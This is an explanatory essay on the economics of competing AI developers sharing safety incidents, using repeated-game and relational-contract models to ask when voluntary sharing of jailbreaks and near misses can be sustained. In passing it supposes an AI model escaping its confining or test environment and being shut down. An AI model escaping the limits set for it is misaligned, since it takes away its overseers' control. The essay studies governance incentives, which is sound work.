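# Repeated dealings and trust as a basis for sharing safety incidents between competing AI developers

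## What AI developers could tell each other, and why a contract cannot secure it

Competing AI developers tend to run into the same safety problems. If one company's model gives out instructions for making a weapon, or escapes the environment meant to confine it, other companies' models may be close to doing the same. In peer sharing, one developer tells another what it has learned about such a problem. These developers compete for customers, staff and investment, and their promises to share are voluntary. Firms in other trades often keep voluntary promises because they expect to deal with each other again and would lose the relationship if they broke their word.

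Suppose a developer has a red team, a group whose job is to make the company's own model misbehave. The team finds a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request that gets the model to give help it was trained to refuse. The team suspects that the same wording works on rivals' models. The suspicion is reasonable because some flaws affect many companies' models at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these flaws "universal".

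A rival that hears of the jailbreak can fix the vulnerability before anyone exploits it, and its red team saves the time it would have spent looking for it. The developer that found the jailbreak gains nothing directly from sharing it and takes several risks, including that news of its model's failure may spread. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) noted that costs of this kind fall on the organisation that shares, while the benefits go to everyone who learns from it.

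The legal risk is more serious. McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) draws on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms caused by AI systems. A frank written account of what went wrong helps engineers, but it is also the evidence a plaintiff's lawyer most wants. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending, and McGregor expects courts to treat AI systems the same way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, points to evidence from cyber insurance that companies already bury the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence.

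A company that shares safety incidents may also lose a competitive advantage. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at self-driving car companies, which rarely share crash and near-crash records. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private advantage over other companies. Some also feared that the way a company collects and labels its data would reveal how its systems work, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that applies the study to AI laboratories. The post suggests that a laboratory might hold back safety work in order to be known as the only safe one. It is openly speculative about motives and also gives more ordinary explanations, chiefly that writing things up takes time. The comparison with cars is limited because a crash record is expensive to gather and full of engineering detail, whereas a jailbreak may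 be a paragraph of text. The fear of revealing methods is therefore a stronger reason to withhold a full account of an accident than to withhold the finding in the invented case.

### What there is to share

A jailbreak is one of several things a developer could share with competitors, and some would expose the developer more than others.

| Kind of information | What it is | What telling gives away |
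|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A condition that lets someone make a model break its developer's rules | Little, if rivals' models have the same weakness |
| Red-team finding | A weakness found by people or systems deliberately trying to make a model fail | That the teller's model failed, and how the teller tests |
| Dangerous capability | An ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with a biological weapon | No failure, but a clue to how advanced the teller's model is |
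| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A lapse that outsiders would probably never have discovered |
| Safety incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its intended limits | The teller's own failure, perhaps with a victim who can sue |

These kinds of information overlap. Most red-team findings are vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability that nobody fixes can cause an incident. Writers also define "incident" differently. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, while Longpre and colleagues use the word only for events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy.

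Near misses are the hardest of these to get a company to disclose. They carry less legal risk than accidents because nobody was harmed and so nobody has grounds to claim damages. But the absence of harm also means that outsiders are unlikely to find out. The press may well report a public accident the next day even if the company tries to hide it, while a near miss will probably stay hidden, and other developers will not get the warning.

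### Peers, authorities and the public

Whoever finds the jailbreak also has to decide whom to tell. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry non-profit through which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety and security information. It distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions, and is meant to help everyone learn. Incident reporting is formally notifying a public authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an event while it unfolds. Peer sharing is information sharing between developers, though the brief's term also covers sharing with researchers, governments and civil society.

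An authority that receives a report can investigate or impose a fine, but the report may never reach a rival whose model has the same vulnerability. Reporting duties also leave out many incidents. LawAI notes that California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to report "critical safety incidents". A jailbreak that a red team finds, however, may not qualify. The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses and other minor events belong in voluntary channels. It warns that companies will share less there if anything they share can trigger a duty to report, or if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of an advantage.

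That advice suits the Forum's members, who would bear the burden of any broader duty, but it has some support from elsewhere. Wei and Heim, researchers at RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold its members to account. The threat of a fine discourages reporting by the people whose reports would be most instructive.

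Publishing a jailbreak also informs people who want to use it, which is a good reason to tell other developers in confidence first. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines the promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023, one of which was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". When assessing sharing among companies, the paper counts only information that a company has not already made public. By that standard, a research paper or a safety report on a company's website does not count as sharing with other companies, even if rivals find it useful.

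### Why a contract falls short

The companies could try to make the promise binding with a contract that requires each to pass on, within a week, every jailbreak it finds that might work on another's model. But if one of them finds such a jailbreak and keeps quiet, its rivals won't know there is anything to sue over. A rival that sues on suspicion must prove what the other company's staff knew, when they knew it, and that they saw its relevance to other models, and the other company holds nearly all the evidence. Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, so some suits might succeed, but a company that expects such an order has a reason to write less down. A company could also keep to the letter of the contract by sending trivial findings promptly and describing the serious ones vaguely.

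Brundage and colleagues wrote that a developer that regularly shares incidents gives some evidence that it finds and admits them, but that showing the record is complete would take further mechanisms. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, give the general reason for this difficulty. A formal contract attaches fixed consequences to things that both sides can measure, and it fails where nobody can specify the required action in advance. Toyota, for example, asks its line workers to actively solve problems but cannot say beforehand which problems they will find. An AI company similarly cannot list the weaknesses its red team will discover next year.

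Better drafting would help a little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50 per cent for its written promise to inform peers and governments, because the wording relies on "may" and "aim to". Using "shall" instead would make the promise clearer, but outsiders still could not see what the company had left out. Contracts are more useful for information that has already been shared. They can bind the recipient to secrecy, or limit it to using a finding for safety work, as the Forum's agreement between its members does.

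Candour between developers has to rest on something other than a contract, and ordinary business offers a model. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly about manufacturing in Wisconsin. They often settled disputes without looking at the contract, because you do not quote clauses at another firm "if you ever want to do business again". Of ten sales managers, only two had ever been in a dispute where both sides brought lawyers, and none had gone through a trial. Sellers kept their word because they wanted the next order and because purchasing agents gossip. Economists now call this a relational contract, an informal agreement that each side keeps because it values the future relationship rather than because a court would enforce it. Gibbons and Henderson would rather call this kind of trust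 "assurance", since each side keeps its promises because it will suffer if it does not.

Macaulay called the findings tentative and conceded that the sample might be biased. A bigger problem in applying them to AI developers is that the firms in the study were mostly buyers and sellers, which had no wish to see each other fall behind. A buyer could also usually test the goods on arrival, whereas an AI developer that receives three jailbreaks from a rival cannot test whether the rival knew of a fourth.

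### A single round

The difficulty is easiest to see when two developers, A and B, will never deal with each other again. Each holds one finding that the other could use, and each decides whether to share it without knowing what the other will do. Suppose a company gains 3 from hearing the other's finding and loses 1 by sharing its own. The numbers are invented, but the gain must be larger than the loss.

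| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 1 by sharing. Withholding is better for A by 1 in both cases, and B reasons in the same way. So both withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had shared. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The temptation is the extra 1 that a company gains immediately by withholding its finding when the other shares.

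Even if A trusts B to share, A still does better by withholding. If A puts the chance that B will share at *p*, A can expect 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 from sharing and 3*p* from withholding. Withholding is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. The result changes only if the payoffs change or the companies deal with each other again.

The payoffs might be different. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a disaster at one AI company could wreck public confidence in all of them, much as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, and that companies therefore need ways to police each other or share information. If so, A's payoff in the table should rise when B's model becomes safer. If that gain is larger than the 1 that A loses by telling, A should share even in a single round, whatever B does. This is plausible for a flaw that could lead to a catastrophe,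 but much less so for an ordinary jailbreak, where a rival's embarrassment may even bring the finder some customers. The paper also expects competitors to have trouble trusting each other and making believable commitments, even where all of them stand to gain.

Writers on AI usually describe the situation as a collective action problem, in which everybody would do better if all cooperated but each sees an advantage in not doing so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, applied the idea to spending on safety, where a company that cuts corners moves faster, so its rivals cut corners too. The paper lists conditions that make cooperation more likely, and they also apply to sharing incidents. A developer has more reason to share when it expects others to share, when mutual sharing is worth a lot, when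 mutual silence is harmful, when it would lose little by sharing alone, and when it would gain little by receiving others' reports without sharing its own. As the arithmetic above shows, expecting others to share can change the decision only if the payoffs are more favorable to sharing than those in the table.

Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, call incident sharing "a classic collective action problem", because a developer that shares its incidents harms its own reputation and cannot trust competitors to share theirs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the resulting free-riding, in which each company gains when its competitors improve their security but would prefer not to pay for improvements of its own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds legal obstacles to these commercial ones, including liability and antitrust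 law (the law against agreements between competitors that restrain competition).

These arguments are about incentives, and there is less direct evidence of what developers do. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found little sign that developers pass the reports they receive to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. But such a survey would miss confidential exchanges, and the Frontier Model Forum states in its *Progress Update* that its members have made such exchanges.

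Askell and colleagues thought the single-round model was too pessimistic. Companies that meet again can return a favour or punish a betrayal, which gives each of them a reason to cooperate early. The researchers also warned that very rapid progress in AI could make development resemble a single round. The question is therefore whether rival AI developers deal with each other often enough, and see enough of what the others hold back, for the value of future dealings to outweigh the temptation to keep a finding quiet. It also matters under what competitive conditions that would stop being true.

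## When a promise to share enforces itself

Two developers that expect to keep dealing with each other can each threaten to stop sharing if the other does, and that threat may be enough to make both keep their promise. Suppose that in every round, which might be a month or a quarter, A and B each find one thing that the other could use. A developer that shares what it found loses *c*, and the other gains *b*. In the single-round table, *b* was 3 and *c* was 1. Here *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, so the sharer's loss is slightly larger relative to the other's gain. These numbers are also invented.

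Each company shares in the first round and keeps sharing until either one withholds a finding, after which both stop for good. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. A company that keeps sharing gets 10 − 4 = 6 in every round. A company that withholds gets 10 in that round, because it hears the other's finding without sharing its own, and nothing in any later round. The temptation to withhold is 10 − 6 = 4, which is the cost *c* of sharing.

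Whether 10 now is better than 6 a round for ever depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a company values the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.8, a gain of 6 in the next round is worth 4.8 today, and the same gain a round later is worth 3.84. The whole stream is worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² and so on, which adds up to 6/(1 − δ). So a company does at least as well by sharing if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*.

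Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives *b* − *c* ≥ *b* − δ*b*, which simplifies to

δ*b* ≥ *c*, or δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

The discounted value of the finding a company expects to hear next round must be at least as great as what it loses by sharing its own finding today. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, δ must be at least 0.4.

That threshold is easy to meet. The discount factor covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, give a formula for combining the two. Under their formula, a company that discounts money at 10 per cent a round would keep sharing even if every round had a 56 per cent chance of being the last. The threshold is easy to meet partly because the model leaves out much of what makes rivals hard to deal with. It assumes that each company sees at once when the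 other withholds, that the two are equally strong, and that no finding matters much more than the rest. It also assumes that a company whose partner stops sharing learns nothing from anyone else.

### What a company has to fall back on

A developer that loses its partner would still learn some of what the partner used to tell it. Its own red team would find part of it, outside researchers would publish part, and a security firm might sell it more. Suppose these substitutes are worth *f* a round once sharing has ended. This is the company's fallback. A company that withholds now gets *b* at once and *f* in every round after that, so it keeps sharing only if

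(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b* + δ*f*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ *c*/(*b* − *f*).

With *f* = 3, the lowest workable discount factor rises from 0.4 to 4/7, or about 0.57. The company that discounts money at 10 per cent will now keep its promise only if the chance that each round is the last is no more than about 37 per cent. With *f* = 5, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. Once *f* reaches 6, the company does as well alone as it did by sharing, so it will break the promise however patient it is.

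Only substitutes count towards *f*. A service that told both companies about weaknesses other than those they could learn about from each other, whether or not they were sharing, would add the same amount to each side of the comparison and leave the result unchanged.

Because of the fallback, a better formal arrangement can destroy an informal one. Baker and colleagues studied a firm that pays a worker partly by formula and partly at its own discretion. The formula relies on something a court could check, but it rewards some of the wrong behaviour. Sears, for example, paid its car mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorised, and mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs. The discretionary bonus rewards things a supervisor can see but a court cannot, such as cooperation and new ideas. The firm is always tempted to keep that money. If it does, the worker will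 never again trust it to pay a discretionary bonus, but will still work for the formula pay. The better the formula, the less the firm loses by withholding the bonus. When the formula is nearly perfect, the worker cannot trust the firm to pay any discretionary bonus.

The effect reverses when the formula is too crude to support a profitable job by itself. A firm that cheats then has to close the job and earns nothing from it afterward. A better formula makes the relationship more valuable without raising what the firm would earn after cheating, so the firm can credibly promise a larger bonus. In the paper's worked example, a distortion of zero means the formula is a perfect measure. Below about 0.9, the firm can't sustain any discretionary bonus. Between 0.9 and about 3.2, a worse formula supports a larger bonus. Above 3.2, the formula can't support a profitable job by itself, so a better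 formula supports a larger bonus.

A formal arrangement can make sharing easier to sustain if it reduces what a developer loses by sharing, but harder if it makes the partner easier to replace. For example, a secrecy agreement helps if it lowers the risk of leaks enough to cut *c* from 4 to 3 and is worth nothing once the companies stop talking. A paid testing service that finds part of what the partner would have told makes sharing harder to sustain.

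| Arrangement | Cost of telling, *c* | Fallback, *f* | Lowest δ that sustains sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Secrecy agreement | 3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Testing service | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 0.43 |

With both in place, sharing is slightly harder to sustain than with neither. If the testing service were worth less than 2.5 a round, the combination would make sharing easier to sustain. The service may still be worth having, since it also protects companies that have no partner. A law requiring incident reports could also make sharing easier or harder to sustain, depending on who can read the reports.

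*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson 2010), a survey of this field, describes another way a formal contract can help. In a model by Schmidt and Schnitzer, the contract fixes the quantity a supplier delivers, which a court can check, and leaves quality to the relationship. A supplier that cheats must still deliver the full quantity, so it saves only the extra cost of doing the job well. Two developers could similarly sign a contract to send each other a written report every quarter and leave its candour to goodwill. A company that turned evasive would still have to write the report, so it would avoid only the burden of being candid. The drawback is that the reports would keep coming after trust had gone, and because even dull reports are worth something, a company would lose less by breaking that trust.

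Neither company can see the other's fallback, and each may have reasons to misstate it. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyses an employer that knows its own alternatives while the worker does not. An employer with more bargaining power wants to seem more dependent on the relationship than it is, so that the worker trusts its promises and makes an effort before it breaks them. If the worker has more bargaining power, the employer prefers to exaggerate its alternatives to get better terms. A developer with an excellent red team might likewise pretend to need its partner's findings more than it does.

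### The general rule

The condition for the two developers is a special case of a rule used throughout the theory of relational contracts. The temptation to break a promise must not exceed the discounted value of the future relationship beyond the value of the fallback. In the example, the temptation is 4 and the relationship is worth 10 − 4 − *f* in each later round. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) applies the rule to agreements within and between firms. It also cites such agreements among firms at the same level of an industry, for instance in fashion, the diamond trade and joint ventures.

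In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) look back on their 1989 paper, in which they proved a version of the rule. Their model has a buyer and a supplier, and no court can judge how well the supplier has performed. A promised level of performance is sustainable if the two sides' combined, discounted future gains from continuing at least equal the supplier's cost of performing, and if neither side would rather leave. How the gains are divided does not matter. A buyer with a lot to lose can be trusted to pay a bonus, which gives the supplier a reason to perform even if it has little to lose.

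This convenience is missing when companies swap findings without paying for them. If A values the relationship highly and B hardly values it, A can't use a bonus to give B more reason to keep its promise. The condition then has to hold for each company separately, which is harder when they are unequal. Paying for findings would remove some of this difficulty but would also make every exchange a negotiation over price.

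Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, extended the theory to cases where one side has information that the other lacks. He showed that the best informal agreement can often be the same in every round, so the simple example, in which the companies repeat one promise, need not be badly wrong. He also showed that because only future gains back the promise, they limit what a company can credibly offer, however sincere its managers are.

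A company that cannot sustain full sharing may still keep a smaller promise, which Gibbons and Henderson call partial cooperation. Suppose sharing a routine jailbreak gains the listener 5 and loses the teller 1, while sharing a serious finding has the values used so far, 10 and 4. Routine sharing then needs a δ of at least 0.2, and serious sharing needs at least 0.4. Two companies with a δ of 0.3 could therefore exchange routine jailbreaks honestly for years and tell each other nothing about serious failures. An outsider who saw only the routine exchanges might mistake them for evidence of deep trust.

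Tying the two kinds together can help. If the companies find one of each in every round, and agree that withholding either ends both exchanges, the total temptation is 5 and the total benefit of hearing is 15. Sharing everything then needs a δ of at least 0.33, so companies with a δ of 0.35 could keep the combined promise but not the serious half of it on its own. Malcomson describes the same effect across partners, where a buyer's suppliers all stop performing if it cheats any one of them. Linking makes the arrangements less flexible, because a buyer that drops one supplier for an innocent reason may look to the others as if it has broken its word. A developer that left a sharing arrangement with one rival could have the same trouble.

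### Silence is an equilibrium too

Under the folk theorem, the best-known result about repeated games, any pattern of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium if it leaves each player better off than no cooperation and δ is close enough to 1. In an equilibrium, no player gains by being the only one to change plans.

Patience makes sharing possible, but the companies must also expect it of each other, because the theorem allows many other patterns. If each company expects the other to withhold no matter what, neither gains by sharing, just as in a single round. Permanent silence is therefore an equilibrium at every discount factor, including those high enough to sustain sharing. Sharing in every second round is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.63. The companies could also settle on sharing only old jailbreaks that both have already fixed.

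MacLeod and Malcomson acknowledge that the theory is often criticised for having so many equilibria. They cite the economist Ariel Rubinstein's argument that a model should capture the essential features of a situation and need not predict everything. That defence is fair for some purposes, because the theory identifies which factors matter (what a developer loses by telling, what it gains by hearing, the fallback, and the odds of meeting again) and the direction in which each one pushes. It also implies that a promise that fails the condition will not survive on self-interest alone. But it cannot predict that two developers with a δ of 0.7 will share. A company's accounts also don't show *b*, *c* or *f*, so the figure of 0.4 only illustrates the logic. In experiments, people do respond to the incentives in these models, but they often don't play as predicted.

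The theorem also depends on the developers not knowing in advance which round will be the last. In a known final round, neither has anything to lose by withholding, so both would withhold. Neither then has a reason to share in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The people who run a company know roughly when they will leave, but MacLeod and Malcomson cite a model by Crémer in which cooperation survives among members who each leave in turn, as long as the organisation continues.

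The threat to stop sharing for good has another problem. Once B has withheld a finding, both companies would gain if A forgave B and they started again, and if B expects forgiveness, the threat won't deter it. MacLeod and Malcomson point to a solution that van Damme published in 1989, in which the punishment favours the injured side. In our example, a company that withholds must share for one round without getting anything in return, after which normal sharing resumes. B gains 4 by withholding, but in the next round it gets −4 instead of 6, a loss of 10. The penalty therefore deters B if 10δ is at least 4, which again means a δ of at least 0.4. A has no reason to waive the penalty, because it gets 10 in that round and would get only 6 from mutual sharing. B will accept the penalty if it values the future enough, which also requires a δ of at least 0.4. One round of amends therefore deters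 withholding as well as a permanent end to sharing would, while allowing the companies to resume sharing afterwards.

### Starting small

So far we have assumed that A knows how patient B is. In practice, a developer approaching a rival for the first time has to guess how patient the rival is, and whether it can trust the rival depends on that.

According to several models, partners should begin with little at stake. MacLeod and Malcomson mention Watson's 1999 model and later work reviewed by Ghosh and Ray. At first, each side expects and delivers little, and both do more as the future of the relationship becomes more valuable. Malcomson describes a related model in which a buyer learns about a new supplier by initially accepting lower quality than the two will eventually sustain.

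Starting with small findings can fail to expose an unreliable partner if the stakes rise too fast. Suppose B may be a short-sighted company with a δ of 0.2, which is too low for it to keep sharing. To test B at little risk, A starts with findings a tenth as important as usual, each of which gains the receiver 1 and loses the sharer 0.4. The test fails if A plans to move to full-sized findings in the second round. A short-sighted B gets 1 if it withholds at once. If it shares first, it gets 0.6 now and can take 10 in the next round, which it values today at 2. That total of 2.6 is more than 1, so B shares the small finding and withholds the full-sized one.

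Now suppose that the findings only double in importance each round. If B waits, it gets 0.6 now and can take 2 in the next round, worth 0.4 today, which again adds up to 1. It no longer gains by pretending. If the stakes grow any more slowly, B does best to cheat immediately, when A has least to lose. With doubling, the companies would reach full-sized findings in about five rounds. But the closer an unreliable company is to being patient enough to trust, the more slowly the stakes must rise to expose it early. If B's δ is 0.35, it is still too impatient to be reliable, but A would have to raise the stakes by no more than 14 per cent a round, and reaching full-sized findings would take about eighteen rounds.

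Eighteen monthly exchanges take a long time by the standards of AI development, and incidents do not happen in order of severity. A developer can decide to start by sharing old jailbreaks, but its first serious incident may come in the second month. It must then either tell a partner it hardly knows or stay silent and risk the partner finding out later.

An alternative is to require an upfront gift in each new relationship. In a model by Carmichael and MacLeod, which MacLeod and Malcomson describe, people can promise to cooperate, cheat, and then leave to find a new partner. Cooperation becomes stable if the gift costs the giver more than it is worth to the receiver, because a serial cheat would have to give another one each time. A group of developers could ask each newcomer to hand over safety work that took substantial resources to produce before telling it anything. But there are so few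 frontier developers that a cheat would soon run out of new partners anyway.

### What counts as "relevant"

All these calculations assume that both companies know what they have promised. Gibbons and Henderson distinguish credibility, which is whether the other side will believe a promise, from clarity, which is whether it will understand the promise. Most of the theory deals only with credibility, which a company might in principle acquire at once if its incentives are right. Clarity tends to take longer because the partners need to know what each is supposed to do, what each could do to break the agreement, and how the other would respond.

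Their best example comes from banking. Credit Suisse bought the American investment bank First Boston, and for two years the whole industry did badly and First Boston paid low bonuses, much like other firms. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its competitors, and Credit Suisse raised bonuses, though not to its competitors' level. The American bankers had understood that pay would match the market, while the Swiss owners had understood that it would follow performance. Nobody had noticed the difference because both rules led to the same bonuses when every bank was doing equally badly. Credit Suisse kept to its own rule, and many prominent bankers left.

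A promise to share "relevant" incidents could fail in the same way. Suppose A takes the word to cover anything that might also happen to B's models, and B takes it to cover anything that has harmed someone. For a year, every incident at either company meets both definitions. Then one of B's models gets out of its test environment, and an engineer shuts it down within minutes. No one is harmed, so B doesn't report it. A hears about it months later and concludes that B has been hiding incidents. Under a trigger strategy, sharing now ends, even though each company kept the promise as it understood it.

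Misunderstandings of this kind affect the arithmetic in the same way as any other chance that the relationship will end. If one round in five produces a misunderstanding that stops the exchange, the lowest workable δ rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Vague wording also lets a company that is deliberately withholding incidents claim that it read the word differently. Gibbons and Henderson think the hardest cases are those where one side cannot tell whether the other has misunderstood or is taking advantage.

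The recipient's side of the promise can be just as unclear. At Toyota, any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord that calls a supervisor and may stop the assembly line. The arrangement works only if the worker and the supervisor both know which problems justify pulling the cord and what happens to a worker who pulls it by mistake. Developers would need a similar understanding about whether a company that hears of a rival's failure may mention it to a customer or cite it to a regulator.

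An agreement that no court will enforce can still be precise. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, objects to calling such agreements "informal" because many are detailed and in writing. Two developers could list the kinds of event they mean to share, and discuss invented cases to see whether they agree. Some gaps would remain. Gibbons and Henderson describe a model by Ellison and Holden in which partners cannot discuss some situations until they have been through them together, and a new kind of AI failure could easily be one of those.

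The companies can also choose what counts as a breach. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, gives the example of a seller whose fruit spoils on the way because the lorry's cooling fails. If the seller promised good fruit, its reputation suffers when the fruit arrives spoiled, but if it promised good fruit or a lower price, its reputation suffers only if it refuses the reduction. Developers could use the second kind of promise, so that a missing report leads to a question and only a refusal to answer counts as a breach. This would keep honest mistakes from ending some relationships, but it would also let a dishonest partner withhold each report without penalty until questioned.

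## Models in which competitors share what they know

In the calculations so far, a developer that shares a finding loses a fixed amount, *c*, whatever the other company does with it. This assumption fits a buyer and a supplier better than two rivals. If A's finding makes B's model safer or cheaper to run, some of A's customers may move to B. A's loss then depends on how useful the finding is to B and how many customers the two compete for. A few economic models include this effect, and they give different results on whether closer rivalry makes companies share less.

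### Passing an idea back and forth

Competitors sometimes tell each other useful things, as steel minimills have. Jeremy Stein proposed an explanation in 2008, which *When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) describes and extends. Two rival firms, A and B, take turns. A has an idea that lowers its production costs and decides whether to tell B. If it does, B has a probability *p* of improving on the idea. If B finds an improvement, it decides whether to tell A. B can find the improvement only if A describes its idea honestly. The conversation stops when one firm has nothing to add or keeps an idea to itself.

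Each idea saves β times as much as the one before, where β is less than 1. The degree of competition is θ, the share of each firm's customers who could buy from either firm. The two firms undercut each other for these customers until the one with lower costs earns only the difference in costs. If their costs are equal, neither firm earns anything from these customers. A firm keeps the whole saving on its other customers.

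Suppose A has just had an idea that would save it 10 across all its customers. It keeps the saving on its uncontested customers whether or not it tells B. If it stays silent, it also earns 10θ from the contested ones, but the conversation is over. If it tells B, it gives up the 10θ and may hear an improvement worth 10β, which may lead to another worth 10β², and so on. Allowing for the chance that each improvement never comes, they are worth 10*p*β/(1 − *p*β), and A profits from them only on its uncontested customers. So A tells B if

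(1 − θ) × *p*β/(1 − *p*β) ≥ θ, which simplifies to *p*β ≥ θ.

If *p* is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the firms can keep talking as long as they compete for no more than 48 per cent of their customers. If they compete for 30 per cent, A gets 3 from staying silent and about 6.5 from sharing its idea, but at 60 per cent it gets 6 from silence and about 3.7 from sharing, so it says nothing. The product *p*β plays much the same role as the discount factor, since it combines the chance of another round with how much that round is worth. The condition is the same at every turn, because the value of being one idea ahead and the value of hearing more shrink together, so firms that meet it keep talking until one runs out of ideas.

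In this model, sharing doesn't depend on either firm being able to catch the other withholding. A can pretend to have run out of ideas, and B may never learn otherwise, but A still loses by staying silent because B can't improve on an idea it hasn't heard. This is encouraging for AI developers, who can't see what a rival leaves out. But it works only for ideas that build on each other. If B would be just as likely to have its next idea without hearing A's, honest exchange is never an equilibrium in this model, however long the conversation lasts. A could then give B a false account and keep receiving B's ideas, since B would discover the lie only after the conversation had ended. Silence is always an equilibrium too, as it is in the repeated game.

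Starting a conversation can be harder than continuing one. Ganglmair and Holcomb consider a firm that begins several ideas ahead and must share them all at once for a chance of getting one back. In the example with 30 per cent of customers contested, a firm would start the conversation if it were one idea ahead, but not two. If the firms compete for only 10 per cent of their customers, *p* is 0.5 and β is 0.95, a firm would start the conversation if it were six ideas ahead, but not seven.

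The same condition determines whether two firms that have developed an idea together will share it with a third. Rough ideas can therefore spread through a whole industry while the most valuable ones stay with the few firms that developed them. By this reasoning, if two members of the Frontier Model Forum had jointly refined a good defence against jailbreaks, they would have less incentive to tell the other four than they had to start talking to each other.

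Ganglmair and Holcomb ran a laboratory experiment to test the prediction about starting an exchange. The better-informed player opened the exchange 94.7 per cent of the time in the comparison group, but only 64.4 per cent when its lead was above the model's threshold. Once an exchange had begun, the size of the initial lead did not affect whether it continued. Ganglmair and Holcomb suggest pilot projects and disclosure in stages to make the first step easier. *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2019), an earlier paper from the same experiment, found that a player's beliefs about whether the rival intended to reply mattered more than the rival's ability to do so.

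### Letting a rival do the searching

Sharing can collapse even between companies that do not compete. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two companies, neither of which gains when the other suffers a security breach. Each company spends money on its own security and chooses how much of the resulting knowledge to share. What it shares also protects the other company.

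In the simplest version, shared knowledge replaces a company's own spending. Suppose each company would spend 10 on its own. The figures below are invented but follow the paper's formulas.

| | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Both share half of what they know | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Only B shares half | 5 | 10 |
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 |

Both companies are equally secure in all three cases, so the only difference is how much they spend. When A stops sharing, B has to go back to spending 10. B then has more knowledge to share, which lets A cut its own spending to 5. B has the same incentive to stop sharing, and if the companies are free to choose, the only equilibrium is that neither shares.

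A rule that forced both companies to share would lower their total costs, though it would not always make them more secure. In one of the paper's examples, a company that receives shared information cuts its security spending so far that a breach becomes slightly more likely. An AI developer that could count on hearing its rivals' red-team findings might similarly shrink its own red team.

Gordon and colleagues propose that the organisation running the exchange charge each member for the losses other members suffer in breaches, and refund the losses expected if everyone shared fully. A member that withheld information would then pay for the harm this caused. The organisation would have to measure every loss and know how likely each breach was, which would be even harder for AI incidents, where much of the harm may fall on the public. As evidence that existing incentives were too weak, they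 cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of respondents said their company notified its industry's sharing centre after a security incident. Companies' fear for their reputations could explain that figure as well as free-riding does.

The companies in this model make their choices once. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, also find that nobody shares in a single round, but they then let any number of firms interact repeatedly. In one version, each firm gains a fixed amount from every other firm that discloses and loses a fixed amount by disclosing itself. With the earlier values of 10 for the gain and 4 for the loss, and a trigger strategy that ends all sharing after one firm withholds, the lowest δ that sustains sharing falls from 0.4 for two firms to 0.08 for six, because a firm that withholds loses the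 disclosures of five others instead of one. These fixed amounts overstate the advantage of a larger group, because different firms' findings overlap and telling five rivals probably harms a firm more than telling one.

A larger group also has more trouble working out who is withholding. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that nobody can judge perfectly whether a report is honest and complete. They prove that sufficiently patient firms can still sustain sharing if an outside body publishes ratings of the reports, even if some ratings are wrong. Without such a body, firms can sustain sharing by using a common platform to say whom they suspect. This is another folk theorem, so it shows only that sharing is possible. The model also fixes each firm's security spending in advance, so it leaves out the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues found.

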